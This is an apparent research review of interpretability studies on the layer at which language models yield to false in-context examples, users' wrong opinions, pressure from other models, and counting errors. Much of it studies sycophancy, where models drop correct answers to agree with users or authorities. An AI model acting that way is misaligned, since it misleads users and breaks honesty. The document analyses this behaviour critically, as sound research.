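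About 61% of the gap remained. Other heads may do the same job, and on Unnatural, zeroing up to 75 heads helped more than zeroing five. Zeroing a head can also do damage if later layers depend on its average output.

Halawi and colleagues call these heads "false induction heads", but the score does not depend on whether the labels are false. Given correct examples, the same heads would presumably copy correct labels. The heads may therefore work the same way under both prompts and produce different answers only because the labels differ.

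### What differs at the label positions

Zeroing GPT-J's late attention heads removes nearly all of the late loss of accuracy. With those heads zeroed, the state at the last position passes only through MLPs, the final normalisation and the unembedding, so these components do not turn a good state into a wrong answer by themselves. The late loss depends on information that attention brings in from elsewhere in the prompt.

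That information differs between the prompts from the start, because the label tokens differ. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied these positions in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using correct labels. When they stopped the label positions from attending to the preceding text in the first five layers, many of the model's predictions changed, but doing so in the last five layers had almost no effect. In the deeper layers, the attention from the last position to each label predicted the model's answer with a score of nearly 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing. If false labels work the same way, the position of a false "sport" label already contains information about the preceding vegetable well before the critical layer.

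To explain why the harm comes late, Halawi and colleagues suggest that models encode whether an example is correct only after the critical layer, but they did not test this directly. Heads that copy labels would not need this information, only the class of each example, its label, and the class of the new text. Perhaps these heads act late because the model must first work out the class of the new text at the last position.

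*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) also found more than one step in this process, using prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. It traced the effect to label-copying heads and two other groups of heads. One group, the previous-token heads, carries information from each token to the next and so changes the information available to the copying heads.

Using the notation from the counting case, let $c$ be the model's own classification of the new text and $s$ the labels it has seen. The GPT-J results fit a readout-stage account of $c$, if "readout" includes attention in the later layers, and a representation-stage account of $s$, since the states at the label positions differ between the correct and false prompts long before the answers do. A direct test would copy those states from the correct prompt into the false one just before the critical layer.

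### Whether the lens shows the split too late

Halawi and colleagues prefer the logit lens to probes because a right answer under the lens lies in a direction that the unembedding can read. This is a good argument that the middle layers support the right answer, but it does little to show that the false labels have not yet had any effect, since their influence could lie in directions that the lens does not show. Accuracy and the top token can also miss an early change in the margin between the right and wrong answers.

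Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens and still saw accuracy fall, so the fall is not just an artefact of the logit lens. They used BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models, on which the logit lens works badly. With false labels, accuracy peaked at 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. They did not use the tuned lens to check whether GPT-J's critical layer comes earlier than it seems.

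*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) compared whole states in a related case and found an earlier split. It used 134 pairs of prompts in which Qwen3.5-9B corrected a false claim presented alone but went along with it inside a routine task. The last-token states overlapped at layers 3 to 7, were furthest apart at layers 11 to 23, and were slightly closer again after that. The paper's interpretation is that the middle layers determine whether the model corrects the claim. However, the prompts also differ in whether they contain a task, which could separate the states without determining the answer.

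Two further checks by Halawi and colleagues show that the pattern does not always appear. When they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on a set of film reviews, accuracy still fell in late layers, but stopping early no longer did better than chance. The right answer in the middle layers seems to depend on what the label words mean. They also tried 15 prompt formats on the same reviews. Ten produced the rise and fall in accuracy, four did not, and one gave poor accuracy with both correct and false labels.

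### Newer models

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, used prompts with eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat", followed by a description of a dog. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" in about 100% of cases at layers 9 to 11. By layer 14 this had fallen to 0%, compared with 49% for prompts with balanced labels.

Liu concludes that the model works out the right answer and then overrides it. But the test texts all described dogs, so a lens that favoured "dog" on any input at those layers would also score 100%. Accuracy on the control prompts also dropped by half even though their labels were balanced, which gives some reason to worry. Liu argues that comparing the two conditions removes any bias of the lens. This holds for the difference between the conditions, but the comparison doesn't show that both contain the right answer.

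The patching results don't depend on the lens. In Pythia-1B, Liu replaced the attention output at layers 7, 10 and 11 with the output from a prompt with correct labels. The average probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the control's 0.443, while patching MLPs had little effect. In Llama-3.2-1B, patching five layers closed 89% of the gap. These results agree with the earlier evidence that the wrong answer arrives through attention, although layer 7 of 16 is again in the middle of the network. Zeroing the heads that most strongly promoted the wrong label did not restore the right one, which may mean other heads can take over.

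Liu also argues that false induction heads cannot be the whole explanation. When the labels were five nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", models gave these words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%, although there was no single label to copy. This result seems less decisive than Liu suggests, because a head that attends to several labels at once would make all of them more likely.

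False examples still mislead much larger models. For *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,500 test items in which the examples follow a pseudoscientific rule but the question asks for the real answer. Of the answers that matched either reality or the false rule, 55% of GPT-5.6 Sol's matched reality, the highest share among six recent models, compared with 14% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Among the Qwen3 base models, this share fell slightly with size, from 28% at 0.6 billion parameters to 24% at 14 billion.

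Li and colleagues looked for the mechanism only in Qwen3-4B, and their evidence that it acts in late layers is weak. They searched only the MLP neurons in layers 24 to 35, not the attention heads, and found that the neurons that most favoured the false answer were concentrated in the last three layers, 33 to 35. Resetting the top 50 neurons to their values without the examples moved the logit margin towards the right answer by only 0.07.

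### Early exit as a safeguard

If the middle layers give better answers when the examples are bad, a system could stop there, but it would need a way to tell when to do so. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's confidence. The system returns the first answer whose probability exceeds a threshold, and if no layer reaches it, runs the model again without the examples. The paper tests this on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and versions of both with extra training for early exits, and reports overthinking on all eight of its classification tasks. The layer-by-layer curves it shows for all the tasks come from one of the specially trained versions, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary models.

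The system never stops in the first half of the network, because the models were often confident in wrong answers there. Wynn and colleagues choose the threshold using a separate set of prompts, comparing the error rate with that of the same model given no examples. They can then guarantee, with a chosen probability, that examples raise the error rate by no more than a set amount on average.

The average covers correct and false examples together. If correct examples raise accuracy by 20 points on half of the prompts and false ones lower it by 20 points on the other half, the average harm is zero and the guarantee holds. Wynn and colleagues found that some thresholds kept most of the benefit of correct examples while limiting the harm from false ones, but on some tasks limiting the harm meant losing more of the benefit. The guarantee also depends on the prompts in use resembling those used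 to set the threshold, which they may not if someone writes false examples on purpose.

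## At what stage does a model yield to a user's wrong opinion?

Language models often give a wrong answer because the user has suggested it, a tendency called sycophancy. Unlike false examples, a remark such as "I believe the right answer is B" gives the model no rule to pick up. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the effect of such remarks through the layers and concludes that it appears late and in two stages.

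### A turning point at layer 19

The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Seven models, each with about 7 billion parameters, answered every question once on its own and once with the user's opinion, which was one of the three wrong options chosen at random. With the opinion, the models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across models. The opinion displaced a right answer less often than that, because the figure includes questions that a model would have got wrong anyway. A model that guessed at random would agree with the user a quarter of the time.

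To find where the preference changes, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They took the logits of the four answer letters and rescaled them into a decision score:

$$\mathrm{DS}(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\text{low}}}{l_{\text{high}} - l_{\text{low}}}$$

Here $l_x$ is the logit of option $x$, and $l_{\text{low}}$ and $l_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest of the four logits. A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. The option with the highest logit scores 1 and the one with the lowest scores 0.

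In the first ten layers of Llama, neither the right answer nor the user's option had a clear lead, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. Around layers 16 to 19, the right answer pulled ahead when the prompt had no opinion, and the user's option pulled ahead when it had one. Wang and colleagues put the turning point at about layer 19 of 32. In Qwen, the shift came at layer 22 of 28.

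Their second measure was the KL divergence between the lens's distributions for the two prompts. It stayed close to zero through the early and middle layers of Llama and rose sharply only around layer 23. They inferred from this delay that sycophancy begins as a shift in output preference, and that a deeper change in the model's representations then consolidates it.

### Two stages or two measures?

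It is hard to see how the decision score could change before the representation does. The score at layer 19 is a function of the state at layer 19, so if the score differs between two prompts, the state must already differ too. The KL divergence is no more direct a measure of the representation, because it also compares outputs of the logit lens. Both measures miss any difference in the state that doesn't affect the unembedding's output.

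The size of the logits alone could explain the delay. Suppose A is the right answer, the user prefers B, and the user's opinion swaps the logits of A and B. The table compares an early layer, where the logits are tiny, with a later one, where they are a hundred times as large. The KL divergence covers only the four options and uses natural logarithms.

| | Logits of A, B, C, D without opinion | Logits of A, B, C, D with opinion | Decision score of A | KL divergence |
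|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0.04, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.02, 0.03 | Falls from 1 to 0 | 0.0002 |
| Later layer | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 2, 3 | Falls from 1 to 0 | 1.84 |

The decision score reverses completely at both layers, even though each option has a probability of about 25% at the early one. The KL divergence stays near zero until the logits have grown. If logits grow with depth, the decision score will therefore reverse first and the KL divergence will rise later, even if both reflect a single change in the model. Plotting the raw logit margin would show how much of the delay comes from logit growth.

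Wang and colleagues also patched states between the two prompts, at the layer where the KL divergence peaks. They describe the peak as near layer 23 of Llama, but they patched at layer 32, the last. Layer 23 is probably where the rise begins, since they found almost no divergence before layer 24 in a related comparison. Copying the state from the run without an opinion reduced Llama's agreement by 36%, and the reverse patch raised agreement to 47%. Because a last-layer patch copies the output, its success in both directions doesn't show at what stage the model yields. The 47% is roughly what such copying would produce, since Llama agreed in 46% to 49% of cases in related conditions where users stated both an opinion and their level of expertise.

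Another problem with calling this an override is that the user's opinion seems to have kept the right answer from ever taking the lead. With false examples, the right answer often led in the middle layers and then lost its lead. Under a user's opinion, Wang and colleagues write, Llama "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". This could happen if the opinion had already influenced the model before the lens showed any preference.

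### The opinion arrives before the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, tested this possibility in Llama-3.1-8B and found similar mechanisms in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used only science questions that the model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after the user gave an opinion. The model also had to keep choosing the right answer when they changed that answer's letter or position, so it could not have succeeded by memorising letters.

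The logit lens again showed no clear preference up to layer 16. After that, the right answer rose in the run without an opinion, and the user's option rose in the run with one. The researchers then copied the last position's state from the run without an opinion, one layer at a time, into two other runs. In the first, the user stated a wrong opinion. The second contained no opinion, but two options had swapped letters, so "Helium" was B instead of D. Without the copied state, the model answers B instead of D in both runs, but this is an error only in the first.

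When the letters were swapped, the patch had almost no effect before layer 17, where the letter of the answer, or the information that determines it, reaches the last position. When the user had stated an opinion, the patch began to restore the right answer around layer 12. So between layers 12 and 16, the last position already contains information about the opinion that will affect the answer, although the lens shows no preference. Later heads could still read the opinion from the user's sentence in the prompt, but they evidently do not fully replace what the patch removes.

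Chen and colleagues also patched the output of each attention head separately. From layer 17 onwards, largely the same heads mattered with an opinion as with changed letters, and the effects in the two cases had a correlation of 0.85. Before layer 17 the correlation was only 0.26, because some heads had a strong effect only when there was an opinion.

Linear probes on the outputs of these heads help explain the difference. When the prompt included an opinion, the early heads carried the user's option and not the right answer. The late heads carried the user's option when the prompt included an opinion and the right answer when it did not. In both cases, the late heads seem to pass on whichever answer the earlier computation has favoured.

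Ablating a small set of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and hardly affected its accuracy when the prompt contained no user opinion. This is better evidence of where the model yields than ablating a late component that writes the wrong answer, because the early heads act before the model has retrieved an answer, and it can still find the right one without them. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion was spread over more heads.

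Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same after each of three changes to the prompts: removing the lettered options, having the user propose a wrong answer only after the model had given the right one, and having the user describe hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it. These heads scored low on standard tests for induction heads, so their main function is probably not copying tokens from the prompt.

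In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) found a similar pattern under another kind of pressure. They gave Llama-3.1-8B humanities questions it could answer confidently, along with arguments from three other language models for the same wrong option. Llama gave up the right answer in 76% of cases, compared with 44% when a user merely insisted on the wrong one. Copying the last position's state from a run without this pressure had no effect at layers 10 to 12, but it restored 38% of the probability the right answer had lost at layer 14 and 87% at layer 16. The lens first showed the wrong answer in the lead at layer 17, after the pressure had already had most of its effect. Patching attention outputs had an effect, but patching MLP outputs had no detectable effect.

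In Llama-3.1-8B, the layer at which the model appears to yield depends strongly on the measure. The studies may number layers slightly differently, so small differences in this table mean little.

| Measure in Llama-3.1-8B | Layer | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Patching starts to undo a user's opinion | About 12 | Chen and colleagues |
| Patching starts to undo pressure from other models | 14 | Kumarappan and Mujoo |
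| Logit lens shows the change in the answer | 17 | Chen and colleagues; Kumarappan and Mujoo |
| Decision score reaches its turning point | About 19 | Wang and colleagues |
| KL divergence rises sharply | About 23 | Wang and colleagues |

The difference in layer between the studies more likely comes from their methods than from the source of the pressure. Patching detects any information that later layers use, while the lens detects it only once it favours a particular letter. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that pressure from several models may act earlier in the network than a single user's opinion, but Chen and colleagues found an effect at layer 12 from a single user's opinion.

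This supports a representation-stage account of how the user's preference affects the answer. The preference is present first at the positions of the user's sentence and reaches the last position by the middle of the network. The late heads then write a wrong answer because they receive different information, not because they work differently.

Two other experiments by Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that the right answer does not remain strongly present in the model's state under pressure. They used a sparse autoencoder, which describes a state as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. At layer 19, they took the 100 features that pressure had changed most and set them to their average values without pressure. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 21.9 percentage points, but that of the right answer rose by only 3.5. Subtracting the average effect of pressure at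 layer 25 gave a similar result, with a fall of 32.5 points and a rise of 10.5. Most of the freed probability went to the other two wrong options. An average over many questions contains no information about which option is right in a particular case, so these interventions could not have restored the right answer. But if it had still been strongly present, we would expect its probability to have risen more.

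### Does the model register the error?

Pandey (2026) argues in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* for something closer to the readout-stage account. A model might agree with a user because it has not distinguished the wrong claim from a right one, or it might detect the error and agree anyway. Pandey's prompts have the form "I believe the answer to this question is Sydney. Am I correct?", so the model has to judge a claim instead of choosing a letter.

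Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their average output at the last position differed between wrong and right user opinions. A second ranking used the difference between false and true statements about other facts, which no user had endorsed. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads appeared in both rankings, compared with about one expected by chance. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

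Setting the outputs of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised its agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%. Its accuracy in judging plain statements hardly changed, going from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads control deference rather than knowledge.

The experiment shows that Gemma needs these heads to resist a wrong opinion. But its accuracy did not drop as well, so it must have another way of telling true statements from false ones. The result also doesn't show that the heads had registered the error in the 28% of cases where the intact model agreed, because they were selected by averages over all the prompts, and the model rejected the wrong opinion in most of those. Chen and colleagues make a related objection, that contrasting wrong opinions with right ones probably finds heads that track truth instead of the user's opinion.

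The effect also varies by model. Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong opinion in the test, and zeroing the shared heads lowered its agreement by 61 percentage points. Its accuracy on plain statements stayed at 50%, which is no better than guessing if half of them are true, so this result is not evidence that factual knowledge survived.

Pandey came closer to comparing the relevant cases with a logit-lens test on three models. At each layer, the test takes the average margin in prompts where the model rightly disagreed and subtracts the average margin in prompts where it gave in. The excess is the amount by which the largest gap exceeds the gap at the last layer:

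$$\text{excess} = 100 \times \frac{D_{\text{peak}} - D_{\text{final}}}{D_{\text{final}}}$$

| Model | Largest gap | Gap at the last layer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.12, at layer 19 of 26 | 8.87 | +127% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.60, at layer 30 of 32 | 3.49 | +89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.86, at layer 80 of 80 | 1.86 | 0% |

Pandey interprets the peaks in the two smaller models as a correct judgement that later layers override, and suggests that the process is more distributed in the largest. However, the gap between the two groups' average margins doesn't show which answer the model favours in either group. Suppose a positive margin favours disagreement. Averages of $+25$ and $+5$ differ by 20, as do $+10$ and $-10$. With the first pair, the model initially leans towards the right verdict even in cases where it will give in. With the second, it already leans towards agreeing in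 those cases, so there is nothing to override. The gap would also shrink if the last layers reduced all margins in proportion. Reporting the two averages separately would show which way the model initially leans in the cases where it gives in.

The three models also come from different families, so size may not explain the decline in excess. The lens shows no sign of a late override, at least in the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

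In Gemma-2-2B, the main shared heads attend to the same punctuation and template words whether the user is right or wrong. The difference in what they pass on must therefore come from the states at those positions. This means the model has distinguished right from wrong claims, to some extent, before the information reaches the last position.

Both accounts may be right about different variables. The user's preference may enter the last position early and bias which answer the model chooses, while the model's assessment of the claim stays the same whether or not it agrees with the user. Patching provides good support for the first part. Supporting the second would require finding an equally strong signal that the claim is wrong in matched cases where the model yields and where it does not, and showing that later layers use that signal differently.

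### From Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3

Pandey also argues from a comparison of two checkpoints. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training, and it gives in to users far less often.

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong opinions | 39% | 3.5% |
| Heads shared by the two rankings | 57 of 72 (0.79) | 51 of 72 (0.71) |
| Rise in agreement when the direction separating wrong from right opinions is removed | 10.5 points | 27 points |

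If the error signal stayed the same while behaviour changed, the models would differ in how later layers use that signal. The shared-head fraction is weak evidence that the signal stayed the same, because it compares two rankings within one checkpoint. The fraction could be 0.71 in the newer model even if its shared heads differed from the older model's or wrote a signal of a different strength.

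Removing the direction is a better test. It raises agreement in both models, so both use the direction to resist wrong opinions. Agreement rises more in the newer model, partly because it had more room to rise, but the increase is also larger as a share of that room (28%, compared with 17% in the older model). Later layers may now give the signal more weight, or post-training may have made the signal itself stronger, which would be a change in the representation. Swapping states between the two checkpoints, as Laubrock did for judgements about AI-written text, could help to separate these explanations.

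The evidence that the shared heads affect agreement is weaker at 70B than in Gemma-2-2B. When Pandey replaced the outputs of the 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages, agreement rose by 3.5 points, with a confidence interval from $-10$ to $+17$. This effect was no clearer than the effect of ablating random heads. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, since the 57 heads are only about 1% of the total and other heads may perform the same function. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same ablation raised agreement by 3 points. Pandey attributes this small rise to the low starting rate of 3.5%, but that explanation is doubtful because a low rate leaves plenty of room for an increase, and removing the direction raised agreement by 27 points.

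Pandey nevertheless calls the shared heads sufficient in both models. Copying the heads' activity from runs with a right opinion closed about 13% of the gap in the logit margin, while copying random heads closed almost none of it or widened it slightly. So the shared heads influence the answer but account for only a small part of the difference.

Pandey also ran a controlled version of the checkpoint comparison on smaller models. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Training that rewarded correcting the user reduced agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Before and after training, Pandey fitted a probe to distinguish wrong opinions from right ones and tested it on plain statements. The probe's score (0.5 is guessing) fell only from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and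 from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. In a control run with randomly assigned preferences, the scores changed by at most 0.002.

So behaviour can change a lot while the decodable information about truth stays nearly intact, which favours the readout-stage account for that variable. However, the training changed only attention-head weights, including those that determine where each head attends. It may therefore have changed how much of the user's opinion reaches the last position in the middle layers, which the probe would not detect.

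Models tend to give in even without post-training. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base and post-trained versions of four models under three kinds of pressure. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, the base version gave in at least as often as the post-trained version. When Qwen2.5-7B received the other models' arguments presented as its own earlier replies, the base version gave up 92.0% of its right answers and the post-trained version gave up 37.9%.

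### Other kinds of pressure

A user can also express doubt without proposing an answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?" When Chen and colleagues tested this, only four of the ten most influential early heads were also among the top ten when the user named an answer. Some of the others carried the model's original, correct answer. Restoring the output they had before the user expressed doubt moved the model back towards that answer, so these heads seem to suppress it.

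Of the results in these studies, this comes closest to showing the model override an answer it already had. But the model had stated that answer earlier in the conversation, so the heads may have copied it from the text. Finding the answer in the heads does not mean that the model worked it out again and then rejected it.

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) also studied models that retract a right answer after the user disagrees. They could steer this behaviour best through a subset of attention heads, which attend to the user's disagreement and the model's reply to it. This fits the other evidence that attention carries the user's influence forward from earlier positions.

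Whether the user's authority matters is less clear. Wang and colleagues found that models agreed about equally often with self-declared beginners and experts, and concluded that models do not encode user expertise. They report differences of at most 4.4 points for any model, but their detailed results show that Pythia-6.9B agreed with beginners 51% of the time and with experts 58% of the time.

Their internal evidence is also weak. At the last layer of Llama, the average states for prompts with three levels of user expertise had cosines of 0.90 to 0.997 with each other, but $-0.96$ to $-0.998$ with the average for prompts that gave only an opinion. We should expect such numbers if the cosines were computed after principal component analysis, which subtracts the overall mean. With groups of equal size, the four centred averages add up to zero, so if three are similar, the fourth must point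 the other way. The three may be similar simply because their prompts all contain an extra sentence about the user. A probe for expertise in the middle layers would be a fairer test.

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect of authority in one of the same models, Qwen2.5-7B. On questions it had answered correctly without a suggestion, Qwen switched to a wrong answer in 38% of cases when the user suggested that answer, and in 84% when the prompt attributed it to a Stanford professor. The professor's opinion was also given in the third person, which makes the disagreement between the studies harder to explain, because Wang and colleagues found that models agreed less with third-person opinions. Qwen must represent something about the source, at least in this setting.

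Agreement on matters of opinion may also differ from agreement on facts. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model had given in to a user who pushed back. Some conversations concerned a false claim, and others an opinion on which the model had first stayed neutral. In the table, 0.5 is again the score for guessing:

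| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The probes transferred well in Gemma but poorly in Llama. Steering showed the same difference between the models. The vectors for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and $-0.11$ in Llama, and in Llama each vector steered its own kind of agreement much better than the other. Pandey likewise found that agreement with opinions and agreement with false claims used many of the same heads but nearly perpendicular directions.

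These results are evidence about whether agreement is one variable or several, but not about the stage at which it arises. Baez and colleagues recorded the states after the model had finished its reply, so a probe might only have been detecting what the model had just written. Their results are still a reason not to assume that findings about factual questions in Llama also hold for opinions.

### When the model reasons first

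All the layer-by-layer results so far concern models that answer immediately. Feng and colleagues also asked six models, all released before mid-2025, to reason in writing before answering. On questions a model had answered correctly without a suggestion, reasoning first usually made it less likely to adopt the user's wrong answer. The rate fell from 51% to 25% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 38% to 8% in Qwen2.5-7B, but rose from 8% to 17% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

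Feng and colleagues trained tuned lenses for Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2-9B and tracked the logit of each model's unbiased answer minus that of the suggested one. Before the model had written anything, this margin stayed near zero through the early and middle layers. In prompts with a suggestion, it then turned towards the suggested answer in the later layers. Tuned lenses tend, if anything, to show changes too early, so the late change is not just an artefact of the logit lens. But the lenses were trained on ordinary text, which provides little training signal for how a user's opinion predicts an answer letter. The result is therefore compatible with the opinion having reached the last position by layer 12.

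Simply instructing the model to reason moved the initial margin towards the unbiased answer. This shift is hard to interpret because a model that is about to reason will not normally begin with an answer letter, so the margin may compare two tokens that are both very unlikely to come next.

Feng and colleagues then repeated the measurement at ten points through the written reasoning. When reasoning corrected a sycophantic answer, the margin started on the side of the suggested answer and moved to the other side. When reasoning led the model to give in, the margin moved the opposite way. They had sorted the cases by final answer, so the curves had to end on different sides. The starting points are more informative because they show that the lens can initially find a preference opposite to the final answer.

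Their results show that the initial margin predicts the final answer poorly. Each sentence the model writes becomes part of the input to the next step, so a model that reasons can take up or drop the user's suggestion at many positions, and each time the information passes through all the layers again. They also conclude from these results that the input does not determine whether the model will give in. That is too strong, because they always selected the most probable next token, so the prompt determined the whole reply.

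## When a model miscounts, is the count missing or overwritten?

Counting is a simpler test of the two accounts than user pressure, because nothing in the prompt proposes a wrong answer. Venkatesh concludes that models hold the right count of a repeated word until an MLP near the end of the network overwrites it. This conclusion depends on three claims: the intermediate layers contain the count, a late MLP writes the wrong number, and the model would otherwise have output the right one. The evidence for the second claim is good, but the evidence for the other two is much weaker.

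### Which lists the models miscount

Venkatesh gave five instruction-tuned models lists of ten words and asked for the word count as a single integer. The table shows their answers when all ten words were "apple" and when all ten were different. The right answer is always 10.

| Model | Ten apples, spaces | Ten apples, commas | Different words, spaces | Different words, commas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
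| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Each word was a single token in every model, so split words cannot explain the errors. Separating the words with commas helps two of the three failing models, but it makes Llama-3.2-1B worse on different words. All five models, including the two that otherwise count correctly, fail when "banana" replaces one of ten repetitions of "apple" in a space-separated list.

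On longer lists of apples, each model's wrong answers settle on one number. Llama-3.2-1B keeps answering 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answers 14 once the list reaches ten words. Beyond about 30 words the answers start to rise again, and Llama-3.2-3B gives numbers above 40 for lists of 35 to 40 words. So some information about length still reaches the output.

### A probe for the count or for the length?

Venkatesh scored his probes on the 13 prompts by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average count. In Llama-3.2-1B, $R^2$ was above 0.99 from the first layer on and 0.997 at layer 14, where the wrong answer takes over. The counts run from 3 to 15 and have a variance of 14, so an $R^2$ of 0.997 means a typical error of $\sqrt{0.003 \times 14} \approx 0.2$ words. In Llama-3.2-3B, $R^2$ had fallen to 0.95 by layer 26, where "14" takes over. The typical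 error there is about 0.8 words, which is too large to recover the exact count reliably.

Before the first layer, the reported $R^2$ was $-0.17$. All the prompts end in the same token, so their vectors at that point are identical, and the regression can only predict the average of the other twelve counts. That gives $R^2 = 1-(13/12)^2 \approx -0.17$. The layers must therefore have added whatever the probe later detects.

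However, a probe that reads only the length of the prompt would score just as well. Even one attention head that attends equally to every token would provide nearly enough information. If the prompt has $n$ copies of "apple" and $c$ other tokens, "apple" makes up a share $n/(n+c)$ of what the head passes on. With $c = 40$, this share rises from 0.07 for three apples to 0.27 for fifteen.

Other results from the same study suggest that the probe's score has little to do with whether a model can count. The last-layer $R^2$ was 0.86 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.84 in Qwen2.5-7B, which count correctly, but 0.93 in Llama-3.2-3B, which does not. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe's average error around layers 8 to 11 was 0.09 to 0.25 for repeated words and 0.29 to 0.52 for different words, although the model miscounts only the repeated ones. Venkatesh takes this to mean that the model encodes the count more cleanly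 where it fails. But when all the words are the same, the prompts differ only in length, which makes the regression easier.

A fixed-length control would keep every list at fifteen words and vary how many are "apple", filling the remaining places with other words and shuffling the order. A probe that reads only length could then do no better than predict the average count. But this control changes the task, so it may also change the error. In Llama-3.2-3B, a single "banana" in the list is enough to stop "14" from appearing at layer 22.

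Another control is to add filler text before shorter lists, so that the last token is always in the same position. Testing the probe on two-token words would also separate the number of words from the number of tokens. Given six such words, a probe trained on one-token words should predict 6 if it tracks the number of words and about 12 if it tracks the number of tokens.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters on the version with other items mixed in. They could decode the count and the total length separately, along nearly perpendicular directions, so models can represent count separately from length. But the probe got the exact count right more often than the model's own answer did in only three of the six models.

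They also tested whether the models use the count that a probe finds at the last position. On lists short enough for the models to count correctly, they set the component that the probe reads to other values. The answer stayed the same at essentially every layer they tried, in all six models. But shifting the count at every item's position, from the middle of the network onwards, moved the answer in three models by 0.2 to 0.5 per unit of shift. A model may therefore count correctly without using the number that a probe decodes at the last position. Venkatesh's models are different and much smaller, but his probes read only that position, and he did not test whether changing the decoded count changes the answer.

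### Finding the part of a layer that writes the number

The evidence that a late MLP writes the wrong number comes from Venkatesh, who applied the logit lens before each layer, after its attention heads, and after its MLP. If the top number changes only after the MLP, the MLP has changed it.

| Model and layer | Before the layer | After attention | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 14 of 16 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
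| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 22 of 28 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 24 of 28 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 26 of 28 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 24 of 28 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

The wrong answer stays ranked first after layers 14, 26 and 24 respectively, which lie at 85% to 93% of the models' depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, though, "14" already ranks first at layer 22, falls behind "10", and ranks first again at layer 26.

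Results for other list lengths make it doubtful that this last change overwrites a correct count. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top number before layer 26 is 6 for seven words, 8 for nine, and 10 for ten, eleven and twelve. Of the five lengths Venkatesh reports, the number is right only for ten, the length used in the main experiment.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the highest-ranked number before layer 14 is 12 for every length tested from 8 to 15, so for ten words the MLP replaces one wrong number with another. "10" is among the top five at that layer but never ranks first.

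Venkatesh's probe recovers the length of the list almost perfectly at layer 14, so the state must change with length. This contradicts his inference, from the constant "12", that the MLP receives the same input whatever the length. The lens shows only the leading number, so most of the information about length must lie elsewhere in the state. A researcher can calculate the count from the state at that layer, but there is no sign that the model has turned this information into the answer "10".

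### What happens without the late MLP

If the MLP overwrites a correct answer, removing its output might bring that answer back. Venkatesh set the output to zero in both Llama models. In the larger one, he also replaced it with its average over lists of different words.

| Number of words | 1B, unchanged | 1B, layer-14 MLP zeroed | 3B, layer-26 MLP zeroed | 3B, layer-26 MLP averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
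| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

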